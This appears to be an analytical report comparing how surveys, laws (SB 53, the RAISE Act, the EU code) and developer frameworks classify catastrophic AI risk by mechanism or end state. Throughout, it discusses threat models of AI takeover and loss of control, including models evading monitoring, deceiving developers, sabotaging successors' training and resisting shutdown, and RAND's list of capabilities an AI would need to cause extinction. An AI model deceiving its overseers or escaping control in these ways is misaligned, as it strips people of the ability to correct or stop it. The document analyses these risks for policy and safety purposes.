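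Almost all respondents also answered a broader question. They were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the mean had fallen from 14% in 2022 to 9%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

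These answers don't give a separate figure for extinction. A researcher who answered 5% might have meant a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says she chose the wider wording because she was interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. She says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. Several respondents wrote in other outcomes, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction. She accepts that reporting the result as a "risk of extinction" can be misleading, partly because the word may make readers think of different causes.

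The survey invited about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, but this probably doesn't explain the result. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans also had a median of 5%. The choice of respondents can matter a great deal in other surveys, though. In February 2026, AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

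AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

### How likely it is and how much people worry

Only 3.4% of answers in a University College London survey of AI researchers mentioned existential risk, which seems at first to contradict the 5% median. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 people answered this question in their own words. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

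But 5% is the median probability given for extinction, while 3.4% is the share of answers that named extinction as the greatest worry. If a hundred researchers all thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction, three of them might name extinction as their greatest worry, while the others named misinformation or unemployment, which they considered almost certain and could already see happening. The median probability of extinction would still be 5% if all hundred named extinction instead.

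Respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues ranked an everyday harm as the top concern but still gave a real chance to something much worse. Their median estimates for extinction or severe disempowerment were 5% or 10%. When they rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, the spread of false information came first, and 86% of those who answered that question said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

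The 3.4% also depends on how the London researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), concentration of power (3.9%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One person feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, and the researchers put that answer under disempowerment, although many writers would call it an existential risk. These three categories and existential risk together cover between 4.0% and 12.3% of answers, depending on how much they overlap, since an answer could belong to as many as three categories. Some of the answers about control or power may have concerned much smaller problems, so the share who feared a permanent catastrophe could be lower than that range suggests.

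O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, and for not letting them frame the risks in their own way. This is a fair point about what people care about. Respondents asked about extinction have to consider it, even if they would never otherwise have thought of it. Answers to an open question show what comes to mind unprompted, and in 2024 that was seldom extinction.

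They go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. But in the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey is good evidence that researchers' main worries were varied and mostly about nearer harms. It can't show that they considered extinction unlikely, because they weren't asked how likely it was.

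The results of both surveys also depend on who chose to reply. About 7.6% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited started their survey, and the 4,260 responses they analysed equal about 4.3% of the invitations. Comparing worry with probability properly would require asking the same researchers for both, with a separate probability for each end state.

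## Which axis do laws and developers' safety policies use?

Laws and developers' safety policies mostly classify AI risks by mechanism, and none of them classifies risks by end state. The California and New York laws also set a severity threshold. A pandemic that AI helped to cause fits all their definitions. Whether any of them covers a world in which people are alive but permanently powerless depends on how it came about.

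### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. The full definition is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws. The risk must be foreseeable and material and meet two further conditions.

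The first test is severity. The developer's model must be liable to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. The second test is mechanism. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
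- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Many events pass only one of the tests. If a bridge collapsed and killed 200 people because an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculations, the harm would be severe enough, but the mechanism would not be on the list. A model that escaped from its developer's computers and then did nothing would meet the mechanism test without causing any harm. The harm must also come from a "single incident". If a model committed 400 unrelated thefts of $5 million each, it would have stolen $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

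The threshold is very low by the standards of writing on catastrophic risk. Grey and Segerie's figure of about 800 million people affected is 16 million times as high. On the scale Saeri and colleagues used in their survey, 51 deaths would count as "substantial", two levels below "catastrophic". Under the act, an incident with 51 victims and the extinction of humanity are the same kind of event, and the definition does not depend on whether the harm is permanent.

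The legislature's findings mention risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They leave out the third group of risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, called systemic risks, which includes risks to human autonomy.

New York's version is almost identical. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment adopted California's term "catastrophic risk" and tied the harm to a single incident. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a fall in share value is not a loss of property, and developers can still argue that somebody else was responsible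 for the harm.

### The European list

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk much more broadly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, specifies four such risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must always assess these four and are expected to look for others.

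None of the four risks is defined by a minimum number of deaths. Loss of control, for instance, means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not anyone is hurt. The code also asks developers to model the pathways by which each risk could arise, so it is closer to a pathway-first scheme than the American acts.

The code includes concentration of power in a long list of examples that developers must draw on when they look for risks beyond the four. The list also includes threats to democratic processes, economic security and "non-human welfare". A developer could therefore assess the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship, or of vast animal suffering, but the code does not require every developer to do so.

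Permanence plays a minor role. Being "difficult or impossible to reverse" is one of six characteristics that can help mark a risk as systemic, and it includes changes that people could undo with extraordinary effort. Irreversibility also affects reporting deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report a death.

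### What triggers safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

The laws resemble company policies partly because the companies wrote theirs first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Laws now also shape company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, takes its threshold of harm from California's law and its four categories from the EU code.

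Within each category except manipulation, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. A model reaches the second tier for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. For loss of control, a second-tier model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. At the third tier, even close monitoring cannot reliably rule out that the model is evading human control, and the model may be able to acquire resources while people actively try to stop it. OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It has no category for concentration of power, although it includes election interference under manipulation.

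OpenAI also has an older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, with its own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) called this policy "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new framework. Under the April 2025 version, the company does not release a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model.

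Anthropic defines the harm differently. In a footnote to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, the company sets aside statutory definitions for the purposes of the policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This is the nearest any of these texts comes to an end state. But the thresholds that call for stronger safeguards still depend mostly on capabilities:

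- **Known weapons.** A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- **New weapons.** A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".
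- **Automated research.** AI can replace or greatly speed up top research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power.

The third threshold refers to permanence, but applies it to the increase in risk rather than to the catastrophe itself, which may never happen. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, as when a system secretly affects how its successors are trained. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which applies the policy to particular models, likewise assesses reversible and irreversible threats from misalignment separately.

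The fourth threshold comes closest to addressing concentration of power. Anthropic recommends that once AI reaches it, developers restrict and monitor their own staff so that nobody, including the chief executive, can get round the rules on using the models. This would help prevent a coup by someone inside an AI company, but it would do less to stop a head of government from lawfully using AI to weaken the courts.

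### Three test cases

Three invented cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, a model gives a small group expert help in engineering a virus, and the group releases it, killing three million people. In the second, a misaligned AI system escapes from its developer and takes control of the computers that run governments, banks and armies, but nobody dies. In the third, the freight company's system gradually takes over the economy with the approval of the company's directors.

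| Case | California and New York | EU code | OpenAI, 2026 framework | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Covered: over 50 deaths and "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon | Covered: CBRN "attacks or accidents" | Covered: CBRN | Covered: weapons thresholds |
| Takeover in which nobody dies | Covered if many people are seriously injured or property losses exceed $1 billion | Covered: loss of control | Covered by loss of control, if a bloodless takeover is "severe harm" | Covered: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
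| Slow disempowerment | Outside: no "single incident" | Covered only if a developer identifies it as a further risk | Probably outside | No threshold clearly applies |

The pandemic is the easy case, but small changes to it could affect whether the rules cover it. Suppose a laboratory used a model to help design a vaccine, and a dangerous virus leaked by accident. The European code covers accidents, but the first mechanism on California's list requires a weapon. SB 53 also excludes risks from information publicly available in much the same form, so a developer could argue that its model only repeated what was in a textbook.

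The bloodless takeover clearly involves a mechanism on the American list, because the system has evaded its developer's control. Whether it passes the severity test depends largely on whether people lose money or property. A system that emptied the world's bank accounts would easily pass, since "property" includes intangible property. A system that left people's money and property in their names but dictated what they did with it might not.

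This gap is probably less serious than it looks. The acts cover foreseeable risks, and a developer who foresaw a real chance of an AI takeover would also have to foresee a real chance of it killing more than 50 people. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average. The definition therefore covers most of the pathway, though not every outcome.

The rules for reporting incidents have a similar gap. Under both acts, a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It must also report when a model deceives the developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This second requirement applies even if nobody has been hurt, so a regulator could learn of an attempted takeover early. The deadline is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, which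 might be too slow for a takeover that takes only a weekend.

The American definition fits a human seizure of power less well than an AI takeover. If a general ordered obedient military robots to storm a parliament, the model running them would not be evading anyone's control or acting without human oversight. The coup could kill thousands of people without involving any of the three mechanisms. A coup that relied on a secretly loyal model might involve one, because a model that served the plotters while pretending to serve the defence ministry would be evading its user's control. Both acts also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, so they would not cover a president who used AI to entrench himself by legal means.

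Slow disempowerment meets almost no part of the American definition. Nobody dies, nothing is destroyed, the purchases are legal, and the directors approve each one. There is no incident to report, and even if the losses to competitors far exceeded $1 billion, they would be spread over twenty years of ordinary business.

The European code is more promising, because the AI Act's definition includes harm to "society as a whole". A developer could reasonably identify permanent dependence on AI as a concentration of power that would be very hard to reverse. It could even argue that people had lost the ability to shut the model down, since doing so would stop food deliveries within a week. But someone could still physically switch it off, and the code does not settle whether that ability counts if the consequences are too severe for anyone to use it. The risk would also have to be specific to the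 most advanced models, whereas people could lose their influence through the use of thousands of ordinary ones.

Anthropic's broad definition of catastrophic risk might cover the freight company's world as an existential threat, but its risk thresholds fit that world less well. The threshold on automated research concerns "rapid disruptions" to the balance of power, and the threshold on high-stakes settings concerns sabotage. Neither has to happen when owners willingly hand over control.

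### Why count deaths and capabilities?

California's legislature does not explain in its findings why it chose 50 deaths and $1 billion, but it calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Deaths and financial losses suit that kind of reporting because a court can count them after an incident. A permanent loss of influence is much harder to establish, as Rosenberg and colleagues found when they looked for a test of unrecoverable dystopia.

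A regulator also needs a company to hold responsible. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent, investigators can examine the model's records and its developer's safeguards. But no single developer is the cause if people lose their influence because thousands of firms each automated a few more decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasises what developers can control. He argues that whether criminals can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and tests, and that whether people lose control of it depends partly on how carefully the developer trains it.

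A more basic reason to start from mechanisms is that no regulator could enforce a rule that applied only after humanity had become extinct or permanently powerless. A useful rule has to take effect earlier in the chain of events, and a dangerous capability is one of the first things anyone can observe.

These are good reasons to include deaths and capabilities, but critics can reply that they are weaker reasons to exclude everything else. Deaths are easy to count only after they happen, and before a release a developer has to judge whether a model could contribute to them. That judgement is becoming harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI describes its decisions as holistic judgements, and treats the capabilities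 found in testing as a minimum because users may later get more out of the model.

Developers can also distort their priorities by testing what is easiest to measure. Anthropic lists energy, robotics and weapons development among the fields in which automated research could be dangerous, but for now it tests only AI research, partly because this is easier to assess. This is a sensible place to start, and Anthropic argues that faster AI research could quickly lead to the other threats. But a model could still transform weapons development without passing the test for AI research.

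Other risks besides disempowerment are also hard to attribute to one company. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 because the overall risk depends on many developers, and a company that paused alone might let less careful rivals set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If even the risk from biological weapons requires industry-wide rules, critics can fairly ask why the law should cover a gradual loss of human influence only when one company is at fault.

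A law could track early signs of permanent loss of influence instead of measuring the loss directly. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment suggests some, such as how far a government still depends on its citizens' work and taxes. A regulator could also require companies that supply food or power to show each year that they could run for a month without their AI systems. The freight company would have failed this test long before it owned the banks. However, this duty would fall on companies that use AI, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate companies that develop it.

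## Does sorting by end state draw attention away from causes that could be prevented?

Sorting by end state can draw attention away from preventable causes if people never work back from the end state to what would bring it about. The sorting doesn't stop them from doing so, and working backwards has sometimes uncovered causes that researchers might otherwise have missed. Experiments have found little sign that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms, but nobody has measured how it affects the choices of funders, regulators or experts.

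### The case against starting from outcomes

Every safeguard works on some step before the end state, such as when a government inspects a laboratory or limits what an AI system may buy. Anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe therefore has to study its causes eventually, and arguing over which catastrophe it would be can look like a waste of time.

A single end state also covers causes that need different safeguards. Warehouses that people can run by hand would weaken the freight company's hold, but they would not stop a military AI system from seizing power in a weekend. A planner who thinks only of "disempowerment" may pay for the warehouses and assume that both risks have been dealt with.

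Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a similar complaint about public debate. In one popular story, AI helps somebody design a virus that kills everyone. Although the virus does the killing, the story makes people worry about AI rather than about how little the world spends on studying such viruses. If such a virus is possible, people could eventually design it without AI. Benthall, who supports regulating AI, concludes that anyone serious about this danger should want stronger public health institutions and legal liability for whoever creates such a virus by any means.

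That is a good argument for spending more on public health, but the delay could matter a great deal, because ten extra years might be enough to develop better vaccines. AI could also increase the number of people able to make the virus, so safeguards on AI models would still be useful.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several critics' objections to the survey in which Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction and disempowerment. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought they focused on how much to worry, when researchers should be analysing each risk carefully and setting policy to reduce it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the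 survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism", and called such vague ideas a smokescreen for more urgent problems.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI believe the focus on existential risk draws attention away from other issues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

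Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She said that there should be at least one survey about it, though not to the exclusion of everything else, and that the different concerns "all add together" as a reason to be careful.

Van Erven's complaint is only partly fair, because one version of the question did name a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI. But that cause is too broad to suggest any particular safeguard. Grace's reply is convincing about what people worry about, since the same researchers could rank false information as their top concern and still give extinction a real chance. It is less convincing about money, staff and parliamentary time. A research council that pays for one study, for example, may have to turn down another.

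The dispute reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios described "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from criminals using AI as a weapon to systems that escape human control.

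Some of the response was about whether everyone could die. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI already does harm and poses many risks, but challenged those who predict extinction to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Marcus also argued that a decade of such predictions had enriched the leading AI companies, because investors put in billions more after each warning. That is hard to establish, since investors had other reasons to back a fast-growing industry. Marcus considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. People could agree about that danger whatever they think of extinction, but arguing over whether anyone would survive doesn't help them discuss it.

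### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, develop the charge into a different way of studying existential risk. They borrow a formula from research on disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the external source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and the exposure is how far those systems are in the hazard's reach. An earthquake is a hazard, but it causes a disaster only if there are buildings too weak to withstand it (vulnerability) and they stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). Liu and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards that could destroy humanity in a single event. Past civilisations often declined slowly as several problems made one another worse, and a "boring apocalypse" of this kind could be more likely than a sudden one.

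One classification sorts vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as the need for food. Others exist because people have failed to act, for instance by not setting up an effective global body to manage crises. Some come from carelessness, such as building centralised power grids with the same weaknesses everywhere. People also maintain some on purpose, as when an intelligence service leaves a flaw in important software to use against a rival. Laws can do much to reduce the weaknesses in power grids and software, though they can't remove the need for food.

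Invented numbers show why this approach is attractive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system attacks the world's power grids, that the attack would succeed in half of cases because the grids are connected to the internet, and that a society without power has a 10% chance of never recovering. The risk of permanent collapse is then

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 1%.

If the attack would succeed half the time, disconnecting enough equipment to lower that to a quarter would halve the risk. Halving the chance of an attack would have the same effect, but an electrical engineer could disconnect the equipment without knowing how to make AI safe.

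Liu and colleagues argue that the focus on superintelligence in work on AI has made the core problem look like the technical one of matching a system's goals to human values. Governments that lack political will might then fund technical research and consider the problem solved. But AI far less capable than superintelligence could also contribute to a catastrophe. Surveillance that helps the police catch someone engineering a pandemic could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, and AI that can locate hidden nuclear weapons could make nuclear deterrence less stable.

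Liu and colleagues largely accept Bostrom's description of the outcome to avoid, and object to the narrow range of pathways that researchers have studied, so their argument is less of an objection to end states than it may seem. They criticise researchers for starting from a dramatic cause. Someone who started from "civilisation collapses and never recovers", and asked what could cause it, would have good reason to study power grids and the world's dependence on a few staple crops.

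They also accept that resilience cannot protect against some hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. People who expect a superintelligence to overcome any defence may see it as another such hazard. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* says that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true of measures that only improve life for survivors. But the same researcher thinks humanity could go extinct after gradually losing its influence, in which case institutions that can still work without AI might help prevent extinction.

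### Working back from extinction

A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, started from one end state, human extinction, and looked for what could cause it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who co-led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove themselves wrong. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation, and they asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They took three threats often considered existential and worked out what it would take for each to kill every human being.

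| Threat | What the team found | Measure that Vermeer recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to extinction, even with all of the more than 12,000 warheads | Reduce the number of nuclear weapons |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction is possible, but AI would also have to reach communities that isolate themselves | Improve pandemic surveillance |
| Extreme global warming | A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable | Restrict those gases |

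A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A few hundred megatons of gas, by contrast, is less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the gases are a "true extinction threat", although the team found it unclear how AI would play a key part in producing them.

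The team also identified four things an AI system would need to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. In a fault tree, these would sit below an AND gate, because the attempt would fail if any one were missing. Each therefore gives defenders a place to intervene. Someone who started from misuse or misalignment might overlook the need to run without maintenance. As people died, power stations and data centres would stop working, while the AI system would still have to find the survivors.

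Benthall found it odd that fear of extinction from AI did not make people more concerned about pandemics and nuclear disarmament. Starting from extinction led RAND to make recommendations on both. The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also starts from the worst outcome, then describes the abilities an AI system would need to cause it, such as evading oversight and resisting shutdown, and safeguards such as kill switches.

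RAND also narrowed its search by choosing extinction as the end state. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. An AI system that gained control of humanity in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

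The Dutch example doesn't show that an AI system could force a surrender, since Germany had an army ready to occupy the country. But the objection does identify a gap. The RAND team concluded that extinction would be plausible only if somebody intended it, whereas Greenblatt thinks the most likely route to extinction is a side effect of industrial expansion after a takeover. A team that started from "humans have permanently lost control" would have found the takeover first and could then have asked what might happen to the survivors. Working backwards from several end states would fix this, because analysts who start from only one may miss causes that they would find from another.

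Lists of outcomes have also included risks that a search for misaligned AI would miss. In 2002, Bostrom listed the risk that a small group would control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. The AI system would work as intended, but the risk belongs on the list because the question was how humanity might lose its future, rather than how a machine might malfunction. We can use the same question to identify other risks, such as people voting freely to make their moral views permanent, or digital workers suffering while their owners prosper.

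*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), however, argues against defining AI safety mainly by catastrophic harms, and against sharply dividing research on catastrophic risks from research on lesser ones. Many causes can produce either kind of harm. An AI system that ignores an instruction to stop might spoil a day's production if it runs a factory, or help an AI takeover if it runs a country's power supply. Vermeer likewise thinks that the careful development methods that reduce extinction risk also reduce smaller, more certain harms.

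### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The journal *Nature* made a popular version of the charge in a 2023 editorial, which, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This assumes that concern about one harm reduces concern about another, an assumption researchers can test.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those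 outcomes were, and how great their impact would be.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

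Distraction would show up as a negative number, and the only one is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second experiment. After the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, that fall narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after the same correction. The headlines did make participants think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely.

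This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people dismiss bias or misinformation. But participants rated each kind of risk separately, so they could rate them all highly without choosing between them. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of exposure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

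Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling, so nobody could rate everything highly.

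Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes, behind inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that affect them personally.

The test measured which messages people found most motivating, not whether a message about extinction makes them care less about jobs. People who had to choose tended to choose the nearer harm, which suggests almost the opposite of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms. Similarly, few researchers in the University College London survey named extinction as their greatest worry.

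Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, which fits the view that a concrete means of harm is more persuasive than an end state. But each theme had only three messages, so one message can distort the result. For mental health, a message about an AI therapist pulled down the average, while the other two came out neutral. Trippenbach and colleagues also think that worries about global security may have raised the score for weapons.

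Both studies came before the argument about extinction reached a mass audience. On 30 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon's post, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were concerned about jobs. In October, worry about jobs was high in both parties, according to a poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). People were still worried about nearer harms after a month of headlines about extinction, though the polls can't show whether those worries would otherwise have been stronger.

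There is much less evidence about institutions. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears of a threat to human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although a committee accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The same paper argues that people in rich countries who put existential risk first may overlook suffering already happening elsewhere, citing misinformation in Kenya as an example. These warnings show that some people take distraction seriously, but they don't show that it has happened. Finding out would require tracking grants, jobs and legislative time over several years to see whether work on present harms lost out. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues tested the choices of experts or funders.

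### What AI safety leaders want more of

A survey from February 2026 comes closer to those choices. Its respondents were 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were about to attend a summit on the subject. Their median estimate for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Several respondents objected to combining extinction and disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third found disempowerment hard to define because most people already have little control over how they spend their time. Two respondents could therefore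 both have answered 25% while expecting very different futures.

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into particular areas, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Area | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Improving futures in which humanity survives | +0.51 |
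| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort on the risk of human takeover. The slightly negative result for misaligned AI came almost entirely from respondents who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more effort. Only 15% chose technical safety research when asked which kinds of work most needed more resources, and options such as advocacy and policy ranked higher.

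The organisers asked respondents to estimate probabilities by end state, but most of their questions about effort were divided by pathway. A respondent whose only estimate combined two end states could still want more work on coups and less on misaligned AI. This counts against the idea that thinking about end states stops people from distinguishing causes, at least among people who think about them professionally.

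The sample limits what the survey can show. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, given them essays arguing for more work on human takeovers, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. The critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. A defender of the survey replied that guests' votes had soon decided which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading much. The critic also found the question about effort confusing, because some respondents may have wanted more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed total and scored some areas negatively to balance the rest.

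Another commenter noted that people who work on AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and were unlikely to attend such a summit. They are also among the people most likely to call existential risk a distraction. The respondents were dividing effort among existential risks, so their answers cannot show whether existential risk as a whole takes too much effort away from everything else.

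### When does the end state change what to do?

A distinction between end states matters for prevention when it changes which action is best. If the same safeguard is best whichever end state people expect, they can agree on it even if they disagree about the end state.

**Extinction or survival after a takeover.** In the Redwood Research notes on AI takeover, Greenblatt says that it probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%. Either way, humans lose power and the future is likely to be much worse. An invented choice between two measures shows when he is right. Prevention stops one takeover in ten. Protection leaves the number of takeovers unchanged but saves humanity in half of those that would have killed everyone, for example with shelters and vaccines. Let extinction have a badness of 100, let D be the badness of surviving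 without power, and let p be the share of takeovers that end in extinction. The gain per expected takeover is

prevention: 0.1 × [100p + D(1 − p)]

protection: 0.5 × p × (100 − D).

| Badness of surviving without power | Extinction in 25% of takeovers | Extinction in 90% of takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| D = 80 | Prevention 8.5, protection 2.5 | Prevention 9.8, protection 9.0 |
| D = 20 | Prevention 4, protection 10 | Prevention 9.2, protection 36 |

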